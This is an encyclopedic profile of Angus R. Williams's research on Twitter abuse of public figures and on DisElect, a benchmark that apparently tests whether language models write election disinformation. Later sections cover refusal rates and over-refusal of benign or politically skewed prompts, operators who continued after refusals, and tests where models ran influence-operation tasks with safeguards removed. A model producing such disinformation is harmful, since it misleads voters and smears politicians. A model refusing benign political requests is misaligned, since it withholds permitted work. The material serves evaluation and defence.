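# Angus R. Williams: research on online abuse and AI-written election disinformation

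## Career, colleagues and publications

Angus R. Williams is a data scientist who has worked on online safety at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence. Williams's earlier research is mainly about abuse of public figures on Twitter (now X), specifically UK members of parliament (MPs), professional footballers and journalists. The later research is mainly about large language models (LLMs), which are programs trained on large amounts of text that write text in response to an instruction, called a prompt. Williams and colleagues tested whether LLMs would write election disinformation on request, and whether people could tell the results from human writing. The papers have between three and ten authors each, so their findings and opinions are not Williams's alone.

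Williams took an MEng, an undergraduate master's degree, with distinction in computer science with innovation at the University of Bristol. The dissertation was on misinformation and AI, so Williams's interest in the subject predates the disinformation papers. These details come from an Alan Turing Institute speaker page for its AI UK event. The page is undated, still contains filler text from the web template, and gives the job title as "senior data scientist" in the heading but "data scientist" in the first sentence, so it is a poor guide to exact job titles.

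Publications place Williams at the Turing by August 2022, when a report on abuse of footballers came out. *Validating Political Position Predictions of Arguments* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2026) still lists the Turing as Williams's affiliation in February 2026. This is weak evidence of a current job, because researchers often list the place where they did the work even after leaving it. However, a footnote in the paper contains the date 4 December 2025, so the group was still working on the text then.

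### The online safety team and the Online Harms Observatory

Williams's team belonged to the Turing's public policy programme, which works with policymakers on the use and ethics of data science in government. In a submission to Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, the Alan Turing Institute (2022) divided the team's work into three strands: building and scrutinising machine-learning tools that flag toxic content, the Online Harms Observatory, and policy advice. According to the speaker page, Williams worked on the first two. The page describes the research as "data-centric AI for online safety", which roughly means trying to improve a model by changing the examples it learns from rather than its design.

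The Observatory was an analytics platform that combined large-scale data collection with the team's own models to monitor harmful content online continuously. Vidgen, Chung and colleagues (2022) say in *Tracking abuse on Twitter against football players in the 2021–22 Premier League* that it was meant for policymakers, regulators, security services and civil society groups. It was to cover hate, personal attacks, extremism and misinformation first, and the government's Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport supported it. The report was one of the Observatory's products. The team used the platform to collect tweets aimed at players, and ended the report's dataset in January 2022 while the live collection continued.

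Ofcom commissioned that report because it was preparing to become the UK's online safety regulator, under a bill then before Parliament. The Turing's September 2022 submission to Ofcom is an example of the policy strand. In it, the Turing recommended that platforms explain their reporting tools more fully, since some experiments had found that people flag more abuse when they know how flagging works. It also warned that organised groups misuse flagging to silence others, and acknowledged that nobody had yet directly tested whether more openness about moderation leads to more or better flagging. Because the submission was institutional, it can't be taken as Williams's personal position.

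Bertie Vidgen was the Turing's head of online safety when the footballers report appeared (fcbusiness, *Crossing the line*). Jonathan Bright later held that post and was also head of AI for public services (MIT Technology Review, *Jonathan Bright*, speaker biography). He had previously been an associate professor at the Oxford Internet Institute and an editor of the journal *Policy & Internet*. Helen Margetts directed the public policy programme and was also a professor at Oxford (University of Oxford, *From 'disaster' to digital*).

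Four colleagues appear repeatedly among Williams's co-authors or in related work. Florence Enock was a postdoctoral research associate in online safety by March 2023, when *Tracking experiences of online harms and attitudes towards online safety interventions* (Enock and Johansson, 2023) reported a survey of the public. Liam Burke-Moore, of the same policy programme, shares four papers with Williams and is first author of one of them. Hannah Rose Kirk was affiliated with both the Turing and the Oxford Internet Institute. Yi-Ling Chung, also at the Turing, worked with Williams first on abuse detection and then on election disinformation.

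In July 2025 the science and technology secretary, Peter Kyle, demanded that the Turing focus on defence, security and intelligence, and on sovereign AI, meaning AI capacity under national control. The Stack's *Turing Institute lines up with UK gov's defence, security and sovereignty* quotes a Turing spokesperson on "shaping a new phase" for the institute. Times Higher Education's *Head of troubled Alan Turing Institute to step down* reports that the Turing's chair, Doug Gurr, said an operational restructure would be complete that autumn. According to Think Digital Partners' *New Turing programme aims to harness AI for national priorities* (2025), by 29 October the institute had closed, spun out or completed 78 projects that did not fit its new strategy. Computer Weekly gives the same number.

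That number does not show what happened to the online safety team, because it covers the whole institute and counts projects that had finished together with those the Turing shut down. Under the new priorities, work on election disinformation could count as national security research, but it is harder to see where abuse of footballers would fit. Enock and Margetts are both named on a 2026 report from the Oxford Internet Institute. Margetts has long held a post at Oxford, but Enock's name suggests that at least some of the team's work had moved there.

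### Publications

Williams is listed fifth of nine authors on the footballers report, which credits him and three others as equal contributors after Vidgen, the lead author. Vidgen and Williams (2022) then presented the findings to general readers in *Nearly 70% of Premier League footballers are abused on Twitter*.

In the report, the team said that their model, trained on tweets about footballers, might do badly on tweets about other groups, such as MPs. Williams, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in *DoDo Learning*, measuring how well a model trained on abuse of one group works on abuse of another. *Cheap Learning* (2024), on which Williams is fifth author, covers the related problem of getting good performance from language models when labelled examples are scarce. In *Journalists are most likely to receive abuse*, Burke-Moore, Williams and Bright (2024) applied trained models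 to 45.5 million tweets and compared abuse of footballers, MPs and journalists.

Williams turned to LLMs in the same year. *Prompto* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2024) presents a software library for sending questions to many LLMs at once. *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations* (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2025) introduces DisElect, a set of 2,200 malicious and 50 benign election prompts for testing LLMs. People from the Turing's research engineering group, including Ryan Sze-Yin Chan, Federico Nanni and Evelina Gabasova, worked on both papers. Williams's 2026 paper with Jordan Robinson is further from online safety. It compares LLMs with people as judges of how left-wing or right-wing a political argument is.

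| Year | Work | Where it appeared | Williams's place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Vidgen and colleagues, report on Premier League footballers | Report for Ofcom | Fifth of nine; one of four equal contributors after the lead author |
| 2023 | Williams and colleagues, *DoDo Learning* | Preprint | First of nine |
| 2024 | *Cheap Learning* | Preprint | Fifth |
| 2024 | Chan and colleagues, *Prompto* | Preprint | Third of ten |
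| 2024 | Burke-Moore and colleagues, abuse across three professions | Preprint | Second of three; joint equal contributor |
| 2025 | Williams and colleagues, DisElect | *PLOS ONE* (preprint 2024) | First of ten and corresponding author; one of six equal contributors |
| 2026 | Robinson and colleagues, political positions of arguments | Preprint | Second of four |

The DisElect preprint (Williams, Burke-Moore and colleagues, 2024) lists its authors' contributions under nine kinds of work. Williams is listed under seven: conceptualisation, methodology, investigation, resources and software, data curation, writing and editing, and supervision and management. Chan and Nanni did the validation, and Kobi Hackenburg and Bright obtained the funding.

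Williams is listed under seven headings, as are Chan, Nanni and Bright, but is the only author listed under all three of software, data curation and supervision. That combination fits someone who did much of the building and also ran the project, though the list doesn't show how many hours anyone worked.

### Terms the studies share

Disinformation is false or misleading information that someone spreads to deceive, while misinformation is spread without that intent. The same message giving the wrong polling date is misinformation if a neighbour passes it on by mistake, but disinformation if someone invents it to keep people from voting. This makes LLMs difficult to test, because the text may not show what the person typing the prompt intends. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim that a model should refuse every prompt in their set.

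A classifier is a model that sorts texts into categories, such as abusive and not abusive. For the footballers report and *DoDo Learning*, the researchers started with DeBERTa-v3, a language model that had already had general training on a large amount of text. They then fine-tuned it, which means they gave it a second, smaller round of training for one task, using thousands of hand-labelled tweets. They kept some labelled tweets, called the test set, out of the training and used them to score the finished model.

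Scoring an abuse detector takes care because abuse is rare. In the footballers report, about 3.5% of the hand-labelled tweets were abusive, so a program that labelled every tweet harmless would be right more than 96% of the time without finding any abuse. Vidgen and colleagues therefore reported precision, recall and F1 instead of accuracy, the share of all labels that are correct.

Suppose 35 of 1,000 tweets are abusive. (The 3.5% rate is real, but the other numbers are invented.) A classifier flags 40 tweets, 28 of which are abusive.

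- Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are truly abusive: 28 / 40 = 0.70.
- Recall is the share of truly abusive tweets that the classifier flagged: 28 / 35 = 0.80.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × (0.70 × 0.80) / (0.70 + 0.80), or about 0.75.

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a classifier cannot get a good F1 score by flagging everything (perfect recall, very low precision) or by flagging only one obvious case (perfect precision, very low recall).

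Each category has its own F1. The classifier left 960 tweets unflagged, and 953 of them were harmless, out of 965 harmless tweets in all. That gives an F1 of about 0.99 for the harmless category. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over categories, so the 35 abusive tweets count for as much as the 965 harmless ones. Here it is (0.75 + 0.99) / 2, or about 0.87. The program that calls everything harmless has an F1 of 0 for abuse and 0.98 for the rest, so its Macro-F1 is 0.49, although its accuracy is 96.5%. *DoDo Learning* uses the same measure over four categories: positive, neutral, critical and abusive.

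There is also a trade-off between precision and recall. The footballers classifier gave each tweet a score between 0 and 1, and the team treated tweets scoring 0.5 or more as abusive. With a stricter cut-off, the imaginary classifier above might flag only 15 tweets, 14 of them abusive. Precision would rise to 0.93, but recall would fall to 0.40, with 21 abusive tweets missed. Which cut-off is better depends on the use. A platform that deletes posts automatically has reason to want high precision, while human moderators looking for cases to review can accept more false alarms.

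All of these scores are calculated by treating the human labels as correct. Vidgen and colleagues give the example of a tweet that tells a player to shut up and calls him a dummy and an overrated diver, which a reasonable person could label as either abuse or criticism. On tweets like that, a high score only means that the classifier agrees with the people who labelled them.

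## Measuring abuse of public figures on Twitter

### Reusing a classifier on a different group

Labelling tweets is expensive and requires people to read a lot of abuse, so in *DoDo Learning* Williams and colleagues studied how far a classifier can be reused. "DoDo" stands for domain (football or politics) and demographic (men or women). The dataset has 28,000 tweets, 7,000 each for male footballers, female footballers, male MPs and female MPs.

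Of the four labels that annotators could give a tweet, critical and abusive are hard to tell apart. A critical tweet makes a substantive complaint about someone's actions and can include swearing, while an abusive one threatens, insults, dehumanises, mocks or belittles. Under the guidelines, annotators had to label a tweet "critical" if its tone was mainly critical, even if it called a politician an idiot.

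The team picked the test tweets at random so that the scores would reflect how rare abuse is. Only 43 of the 3,000 test tweets to female footballers were abusive, so picking all the training tweets at random would have wasted most of the labelling effort. For each group, the team therefore took half of the 3,000 training tweets at random and half from tweets containing at least one of 731 abusive and hateful keywords. This raised the abusive share to 16% for female footballers and 34% for male MPs. It may also have given the models many examples of abuse with obvious keywords and fewer of subtler abuse. Their recurring errors included tweets with sarcasm, niche insults or abuse that relied on emoji.

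Annotators agreed less on the football tweets than on the MP tweets. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was 0.50 for footballers and 0.67 for MPs. Thousands of crowdworkers labelled the football tweets. More than half of them were from Venezuela, and some may not have known English fans' slang. For the MP tweets, the team switched to 23 screened annotators from a trust and safety company.

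Williams and colleagues then fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3 on all 15 combinations of the four groups. The model trained on all 12,000 tweets reached a Macro-F1 of 0.731, and one trained on only 3,000 tweets, spread evenly over the four groups, reached 0.701. Models trained on 3,000 tweets from a single group scored between 0.612 and 0.676, so mixing the groups helped a lot at that size. Quadrupling the mixed data added just three points. Abuse was one of the harder labels to classify. The 12,000-tweet model had an F1 of 0.66 for abusive tweets, compared with 0.89 for positive tweets.

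Models performed worse on a profession they weren't trained on. A model trained on tweets to footballers scored 0.654 on new tweets to footballers and 0.576 on tweets to MPs. A harder test set doesn't explain the drop, because a model trained on tweets to MPs scored 0.682 on the same MP tweets. Switching between men and women made much less difference. A model trained on tweets to men in both professions scored 0.718 on men and 0.724 on women, while one trained on tweets to women did slightly worse on men (0.690) than on women (0.722).

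Part of the gap between professions may come from the annotators, because the two pools may have distinguished criticism from abuse differently. But the tweets also differ. About half of the tweets to MPs were critical, while most tweets to footballers were positive, and tweets to MPs were about 50% longer on average. Models also transferred better between groups whose tweets shared more vocabulary (a correlation of 0.7), so researchers can compare vocabulary to guess whether an existing classifier will work before paying for labels.

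A team with a classifier for one group can adapt it to another using relatively few labelled tweets. In almost all cases, performance on the new group improved notably with 125 labelled tweets from that group, and going beyond 500 usually added little. The adapted models mostly kept their performance on the original group.

### Who receives the most abuse

Burke-Moore and colleagues used classifiers like these to label their 45.5 million tweets, which were aimed at 4,602 people: 1,011 footballers, 591 MPs and 3,000 journalists. The study, published in *EPJ Data Science* in May 2025, covers both direct replies to these people's posts and new tweets that mention them. The classifiers here only had to separate abusive tweets from all others.

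MPs received by far the most abuse. The average male MP received about 90 abusive tweets a week, compared with 11 for the average male journalist and 3 for the average male footballer. In an average week, about two-thirds of MPs received at least one abusive tweet, compared with 28% of male journalists and 15% of male footballers.

MPs also receive far more tweets of every kind, so these totals don't show whether people are more hostile to MPs than to equally prominent people in other jobs. To separate the two, Burke-Moore and colleagues fitted a negative binomial regression, a standard model for counts that vary a lot from person to person. In simplified form:

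log(expected abusive tweets) = log(weeks of data) + constant + a × log₂(tweets received) + b × log₂(followers) + c × log₂(posts that drew a reply) + gender effect + profession effect

The profession effect compares people who match on everything else in the equation. Among such people, journalists received abuse at 11.7 times the weekly rate of footballers, and MPs at 5.5 times. The paper can therefore conclude that journalists are the most likely to receive abuse even though MPs receive the most.

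The ranking of journalists above MPs is doubtful, though, because the model compares abuse per week but matches people on tweets received over the whole collection period. That period was 183 days for journalists, 425 for MPs and 579 for footballers. A journalist and an MP who each received 10,000 tweets count as equally prominent in the model, even though the journalist received about 380 a week and the MP about 165. The journalist naturally gets more abuse per week because more tweets arrive each week.

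A rough calculation from the published coefficients, which is not in the paper, implies that over the whole collection period journalists got 3.7 times as much abuse as footballers who received the same number of tweets (11.7 × 183/579). MPs got 4.0 times as much by the same calculation (5.5 × 425/579). The classifiers also flagged a larger raw share of tweets as abusive for male MPs (11.4%) than for male journalists (7.3%). The large gap between footballers and the other two professions remains, but the paper's headline claim about journalists probably doesn't hold.

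Within each profession, a few people received much of the abuse. Half of the abuse of male MPs went to 2.1% of them, or about eight people. Vidgen and colleagues had found the same pattern in their 2022 report on 2.3 million tweets to Premier League players. Of 618 players, 68% received at least one abusive tweet over five months, but 12 players received half of the abuse. Of the accounts that sent abuse, 82% sent only one abusive tweet.

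Abuse of footballers also depends more on events. Male footballers received half of their abuse on 17.6% of days, while MPs and journalists received half of theirs on between a quarter and a third of days. Female footballers received half of theirs on 0.5% of days, or about three days out of 579, so their totals mostly reflect a few episodes.

The 2022 report shows that peaks in abuse can arise in two ways. On 27 August 2021, when Cristiano Ronaldo's move to Manchester United became news, players received 3,961 abusive tweets, the most of any day. The peak came from the huge volume of tweets, only 2.3% of which were abusive, slightly below the average. On 7 November, when Harry Maguire apologised on Twitter for Manchester United's poor form, 10.6% of tweets were abusive. Total traffic barely rose that day, so a platform that watched only for surges in traffic would have missed the peak.

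For MPs, the peaks coincided with political scandals and changes of leadership. Burke-Moore and colleagues also found that MPs on the left received less abuse than MPs on the right. The Conservatives were in government throughout the period, so the difference may have more to do with holding power than with ideology.

### Men, women and what a count leaves out

In all three professions, men received more abuse than women who had the same number of followers, incoming tweets and posts that drew replies. The difference was 22% for journalists and 26% for MPs, while male footballers received 2.8 times as much as female footballers.

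The result for journalists is surprising because earlier research mostly suggests the opposite, that women journalists receive more abuse than men. Burke-Moore and colleagues themselves call this a consistent finding in the literature. In *Fair game?*, Binns (2017) surveyed 267 journalists and found that women were more likely than men to report often receiving insults or threats. *Why do journalists face varying degrees of digital hostility?*, a study of minority identity and celebrity, found that journalists with larger audiences received more threats, and that this link was stronger for women.

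Both sets of findings could be right, because they measure different things. The Twitter study counts a mild insult and a rape threat equally. According to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, women journalists report being more likely to face sexual threats, misogynistic language and comments on their appearance. A woman who receives fewer abusive tweets than a male colleague could easily have a much worse experience. Surveys can also pick up abuse in private messages and on other platforms, which the tweet counts leave out. But surveys depend on memory and on what each person considers abusive.

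The journalists' genders are also somewhat uncertain. The list of journalists did not include gender, so Burke-Moore and colleagues estimated it from first names, using OpenAI's GPT-4 for the 30% of names that were not clear-cut. This uncertainty probably matters less than severity, because random mistakes would tend to shrink a difference between men and women rather than create one.

### How classifier errors change the counts

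The classifiers make different mistakes for different groups. Burke-Moore and colleagues use the uncorrected counts of flagged tweets, arguing that errors on individual tweets matter less in aggregate. That holds if false alarms and missed abuse roughly cancel out, which happens when precision and recall are about equal, but for some groups the two are far apart.

A simple correction is possible. Multiplying the flagged tweets by precision gives the number that are really abusive, and dividing that by recall adds an estimate of the abuse that the classifier missed:

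true abuse ≈ flagged tweets × precision / recall

The classifier flagged 2,599 tweets for female footballers. Its precision was 0.79, so about 2,050 of these were abusive. Its recall was 0.51, so it found about half of all the abuse, and the true number is around 4,000, or 1.55 times the flagged count. For female journalists, precision and recall were both 0.66, so the true number is about the same as the flagged count.

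The multipliers and corrected shares below are this report's calculations, made by applying this formula to the published scores. The last column gives the share of abusive tweets among the 5,500 per group that the DoDo team picked at random and labelled by hand.

| Group | Precision | Recall | Multiplier | Flagged as abusive | Corrected | Hand-labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male footballers | 0.65 | 0.64 | 1.02 | 2.5% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
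| Female footballers | 0.79 | 0.51 | 1.55 | 0.9% | 1.3% | 1.4% |
| Male MPs | 0.71 | 0.65 | 1.09 | 11.4% | 12.4% | 13.5% |
| Female MPs | 0.67 | 0.56 | 1.20 | 9.4% | 11.3% | 12.0% |
| Male journalists | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.95 | 7.3% | 7.0% | – |
| Female journalists | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 6.8% | 6.8% | – |

The order of the professions does not change, but the gap between men and women shrinks in each. Applying the same multipliers to the regression results reduces the excess for male MPs from 26% to about 15%, and for male journalists from 22% to about 16%. The ratio for footballers falls from 2.8 to about 1.8. Men still receive more abuse, but part of the published difference seems to arise because the classifiers missed more of the abuse aimed at women.

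This correction is rough. The scores for female footballers are based on the 43 abusive tweets in the test set, so the multiplier would change noticeably if the classifier got a few more of them right or wrong. The formula also assumes that the classifier makes errors at the same rate across the whole collection as on the test tweets. This assumption seems to fail for male footballers, since the correction closes very little of the gap between the flagged and hand-labelled shares. Vidgen and colleagues saw a similar gap in 2022, when hand labelling gave 3.5% and the classifier gave 2.6%. Chance in the hand-labelled sample could explain some of the gap, but probably not all.

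### Getting by with fewer labels

Castro-González, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Cheap Learning*, compared three ways for social scientists to reduce the amount of labelling they need. In weak supervision, a researcher writes rules of thumb, such as treating any comment with certain words as an attack, and a statistical model estimates how much weight to give each rule. Transfer learning is the fine-tuning used in DoDo. Prompting means asking a language model for the label, sometimes without giving it any labelled examples.

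The team tried these methods on personal attacks in Wikipedia comments and on film reviews, using 16 to 1,024 training labels. In most cases a few hundred labels were enough for a Macro-F1 above 0.7. When the Wikipedia data had equal numbers of attacks and harmless comments, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached about 0.9 with no training labels. With attacks at their natural rate of about 12%, GPT-4 dropped to about 0.8, and transfer learning with enough labels did best.

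GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had fairly similar Macro-F1 scores for abuse, but GPT-3.5 was much more prone to assigning one label too often. A researcher who used it to estimate how common abuse is could get a badly wrong answer despite its acceptable score. The older GPT-3's score on one set of film reviews ranged from 0.11 to 0.85 depending on the wording of the prompt.

These models are now several generations old. Castro-González and colleagues expected that larger ones might make the other methods redundant, and Williams's later work has moved in that direction, using LLMs to label other LLMs' answers in the election study and to judge political arguments in the 2026 paper. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle. At the GPT-4 price in *Cheap Learning*, and assuming about 30 tokens (word fragments) per tweet, reading all 45.5 million tweets would have cost a little over £3,000, plus the cost of the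 instructions. Researchers would still need a hand-labelled test set to measure an LLM's precision and recall and to make a correction like the one above.

### Repeating the study

Nobody outside the team can rerun this work on the same tweets. The researchers collected them through Twitter's academic access programme, which no longer exists, and lost access on 14 March 2023. Burke-Moore and colleagues can't share their 45.5 million tweets under Twitter's terms, but they offer anonymised totals on request. Williams and colleagues cite institutional privacy guidelines for withholding the DoDo tweets, including the ID numbers that would let others look them up. By contrast, Vidgen and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the full football dataset was available for download.

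Other researchers could still follow the method. The DoDo team will share its lists of accounts and has published its keyword list, and the labelling guidelines are in the paper. Researchers would need a new source of tweets and new labels. To study journalists, they would also need a new list of people, because the directory the team used is no longer maintained. A different result would be hard to interpret, because the platform's owner, name and rules have changed since most of the data was collected. A rise in abuse of MPs, for example, could be due to changes in public behaviour, changes to the platform or the use of a different classifier.

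## Testing whether language models will write election disinformation

For DisElect, Williams and colleagues took the role of someone planning a disinformation campaign and tested whether LLMs would write the text for it, whereas the Twitter studies measured messages people had already sent.

### The operation and the prompts

The team divided a campaign into four stages. The operator publishes a false news item, creates social media accounts for invented people, posts about the news from those accounts, and adds replies that agree with the posts. The posts and replies make it look as if many ordinary people care about the story. Before LLMs, this took a lot of staff. Russia's Internet Research Agency, for example, had 400 people producing content around the 2016 US election.

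The prompts cover two themes. One is false information about when, where and with what identification people in a particular town can vote. Williams and colleagues chose it partly because past operations have struggled to get local details right. The other is false claims about 50 real MPs: 20 Labour, 20 Conservative and 10 from other parties, with equal numbers of men and women in each group.

Each theme has 1,100 prompts. The team wrote one template per stage and filled it with every combination of the variables, which gives these counts:

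| Stage | What varies | Prompts per theme |
|---|---|---|
| News item | 4 claims × 50 towns or MPs | 200 |
| Invented account | 50 towns × 2 political leanings | 100 |
| Post | 4 claims × 50 towns or MPs × 2 leanings | 400 |
| Reply | 4 claims × 50 towns or MPs × 2 leanings | 400 |

Some of these requests don't look harmful. The account prompts are only requests for a short biography of a left-wing or right-wing resident of a town, and contain no false claim. One of the four claims about MPs is that the MP approved a nuclear power station, which many voters wouldn't mind. A further 50 benign prompts are good-faith questions about policies and election details.

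### Collecting and labelling the answers

The 13 models were released between February 2019 (GPT-2) and April 2024 (Meta's Llama 3). The team used some of them through an API, which lets a program send requests to a company's model, and ran others itself, several of them compressed to use less memory. It did not try to get around refusals, so the results show how the models respond to a plain request.

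With 2,250 prompts and 13 models, the team needed 29,250 answers. To collect them, it built prompto, the open-source library that Chan and colleagues describe. Prompto sends requests as fast as each service allows, without waiting for earlier answers, and can run a separate queue for each model. At 50 requests a minute per model, querying all 13 models would take 45 minutes in parallel, compared with almost ten hours one after another. All the prompts and settings are in one file, which makes an experiment easier to repeat.

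GPT-3.5 Turbo then gave each answer one of four labels:

- Refuse: the model explicitly declines.
- Soft-refuse: the model doesn't decline, but its answer defeats the purpose of the request, for example by being neutral.
- Incoherent: the answer is incomplete, confusing or unreadable.
- Comply: the model does what the prompt asks.

On 100 answers that the team labelled by hand, this automatic judge had a Macro-F1 of 0.76. It identified nearly all the refusals (recall 0.98), but about one in six of the answers it labelled as refusals were not refusals (precision 0.84), so the published refusal rates are probably a little too high. The judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was also one of the 13 models tested, so it judged its own answers. Castro-González and colleagues had found that GPT-3.5 tended to overuse one label when classifying abuse. These are reasons to distrust small differences between models,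 but not the main result that explicit refusals were rare.

### How often the models refused

Meta's Llama 2 and Google's Gemma and Gemini 1.0 Pro were the only models that refused more than 10% of the prompts in any set. On average, the 13 models refused 12.4% of prompts for claims about MPs and 6.8% of prompts for voting claims. Even if every refusal came from those three models, they would have refused an average of only about 54% of the MP prompts and 29% of the voting prompts.

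A model that doesn't refuse may still fail to write usable disinformation. The five oldest models, all released by November 2022, gave 83.5% of the incoherent and soft-refusal answers. They seem to have been unable to do the task rather than unwilling, since developers introduced refusals through later safety training. A neutral answer is labeled a soft refusal whether the model misunderstood the request or avoided it deliberately. The average soft-refusal rates (17.5% for MP claims and 21.4% for voting claims) are therefore a poor measure of safety training.

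Newer models did not consistently refuse more prompts. Llama 2 refused the most, while its successor, Llama 3, refused fewer than 10% in every set.

According to the paper's abstract, models that refuse malicious prompts also refuse benign ones. The results support this for Llama 2 and Gemma, but Gemini 1.0 Pro refused none of the benign prompts. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Mistral refused none of the malicious prompts, but did refuse a benign one because they lacked up-to-date information. The benign prompts are also a weak control because they are questions, while the malicious prompts ask for a piece of writing. Asking for a post that complains about something an MP really did would have been a closer comparison.

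### Differences by politics and gender

All three cautious models were much more likely to refuse when the prompt asked for a right-wing persona than for a left-wing one. They also refused more often when the false claim was about a woman or a Labour MP. Refusal rates were highest for claims about female Labour MPs and lowest for claims about male Conservatives.

The three models ranked the groups similarly, with a median rank correlation of 0.90. But there were only six groups, each with five or ten MPs, so a few well-known names could account for much of the difference between them. Williams and colleagues suggest that the models may recognise some individuals better than others, or that safety training may have made them more likely to refuse requests about certain groups. Repeating the test with invented MPs who differ only in party and gender would help to separate these explanations.

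Refusals can depend on the politician in other tasks too. In *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026), researchers asked models for numerical predictions about the 2024 US presidential candidates. Claude 3 Haiku refused to give them for Kamala Harris but not for Donald Trump.

### What the text would cost

Williams and colleagues compared the cost of paying people to write news articles with that of using an LLM. They took a price of about $15 per article of 500 to 800 words from a 2017 report on a Chinese content service. At that price, ten articles a day for a month would cost about $4,500. The same number would cost $0.30 through the Gemini API, or about $9 with Llama 3 on a rented machine. Using a small model on a computer the operator already owns would cost almost nothing.

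The comparison covers only writing and leaves out other work, such as running accounts, avoiding detection and getting people to read the result. It also depends on full articles being as usable as the test answers, although the test asked only for the opening of an article.

I expect the saving to matter most to small operators. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and colleagues, 2026) cites leaked documents suggesting that Russia spends hundreds of millions of dollars a year on digital influence, so $54,000 a year for writers is trivial by comparison. At very large volumes, the saving matters to states as well. The Moscow-based Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024. Paying $15 for each would have cost $54 million, compared with about $3,600 at the paper's API price.

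### Tests of newer models

Developers have since replaced all 13 models that DisElect tested, so its refusal rates do not describe current models. The study used only English prompts, with one template for each stage and theme, and it included no Claude models from the US company Anthropic.

InfoOps Bench, which Jonathan Bright co-wrote after DisElect, tests newer models on claims that Quelle and colleagues collect from outlets and accounts linked to the Russian, Chinese and Iranian states. They keep claims that would do serious harm if believed and drop any that a fact-check finds true. They then ask each model for social media content supporting each claim, using four framings. None of the prompts mentions disinformation or where the claim came from. A model's integrity score is the share of its answers that neither repeat the claim at full strength nor make it worse.

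In July 2026, scores for 17 models ranged from 9.3% for Ministral 14B, from the French company Mistral, to 91.0% for Claude Haiku 4.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complied 44.5% of the time and wrote a toned-down version in another 35.4% of answers. It never made a claim worse, whereas the Ministral models added harmful details of their own in more than 60% of answers.

Model size did not explain these differences, so developers' choices in training probably matter more. Newer models aren't always more cautious. Claude Opus 5 complied 13.2% of the time, compared with about 3% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

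Quelle and colleagues also asked for posts about benign political claims, a kind of control that DisElect lacked. Many of the safer models scored well partly because they avoided political content altogether. For most of the Chinese models, compliance fell by 55 to 78 percentage points when a claim was factually grounded but critical of China, so a refusal can also be a form of censorship.

Anthropic reported much better results for its own models in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026). It tested them on 300 harmful election requests and 300 legitimate ones. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately every time, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so 99.8% of the time. In longer simulations of influence operations, Opus 4.7 did so 94% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 90%. However, Anthropic was grading its own models, and its harmful requests may have been easier to recognise than InfoOps Bench's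 prompts, which give no sign of a bad purpose.

### What real operations have done

Some operations have since used LLMs much as DisElect modelled. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a French advertising agency that used Claude to write and rewrite stories for about 70 fake news sites. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other fake accounts posted comments. Anthropic counted 8,913 or more articles across roughly 20 languages, and saw little visible engagement with most of them.

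Anthropic rated that network two on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (content confined to a single community on one platform) to six. It gave the same rating to an election-manipulation service aimed at Malaysia and sold by an Istanbul technology company. The service profiled voters in all 222 constituencies and ran about 1,000 fake accounts and a fake news site. Claude refused some of the operator's requests, but the operator kept building the service.

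Operations reached more people when they had an established outlet or a convincing front. Before Moldova's parliamentary election in September 2025, a former editor-in-chief of the Russian state outlet Sputnik Moldova spread fabricated claims about the country's president. The same person used Claude to write articles that Russian state media published. According to Anthropic, the operations in its report reached their widest real audiences through state media.

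OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes a Russian campaign in Latin America and an Iranian one that invented journalists. CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) gives their impact ratings as five and four, the first that OpenAI considers high. Most of OpenAI's earlier cases were rated one or two.

The Russian campaign ran a fake research centre, and its fabricated audio clips and other claims drew fact-checks and official denials. But Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material appeared to be original research by local staff, who did not know they were working for Russians. The Iranian operators placed almost 100 articles in about a dozen real outlets, though CyberScoop notes that the stories often drew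 few comments. In these cases, finding an audience seems to have been harder than producing text.

The evidence is incomplete, because developers see only the use of their own models and choose which cases to publish. An operator who runs an open model on a private machine would not appear in these reports. Surveys of published text avoid that problem. *Beyond speculation* (2025) found that about 0.9% of texts in a dataset of X posts from the 2024 US election year were machine-generated, and that the share rose towards election day. But at such a low rate, detector errors could account for some of the total, and machine-written posts are not necessarily disinformation.

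### Where protection should come from

A campaigner and a propagandist might ask for the same angry tweet about an MP, so Williams and colleagues don't argue that models should refuse every prompt in DisElect, and they doubt that safety training can fully solve the problem. They want AI companies and platforms to look for patterns of misuse, and the public and institutions to learn more about AI. They also warn that models that refuse to write from certain political viewpoints could lose public trust.

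The French agency's network is good evidence for looking at patterns. Many of its articles would have seemed ordinary on their own, but on 11 September 2025 its sites published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. OpenAI says in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it too focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions with a model.

But banning accounts doesn't necessarily stop the people behind them. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) describes an operation from Russia that targeted Africa and the UK. OpenAI had written about it a year earlier, and the operators were also trying to use other companies' AI tools.

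There is also a good case for stronger refusals. A company can't monitor a model that runs on someone else's computer, and Williams and colleagues expect many operators to run models on their own computers. For those models, refusal training is one of the few safeguards a developer can provide. Anthropic's 600-prompt test suggests that a model can refuse plainly harmful election requests without refusing many legitimate ones.

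Refusals matter more as models become able to run campaigns on their own. Anthropic tested whether its models could plan and carry out an influence operation without human prompting. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 completed more than half of the tasks when their safeguards were removed, but Anthropic judged that they would still need substantial human direction. The latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards and training in place.

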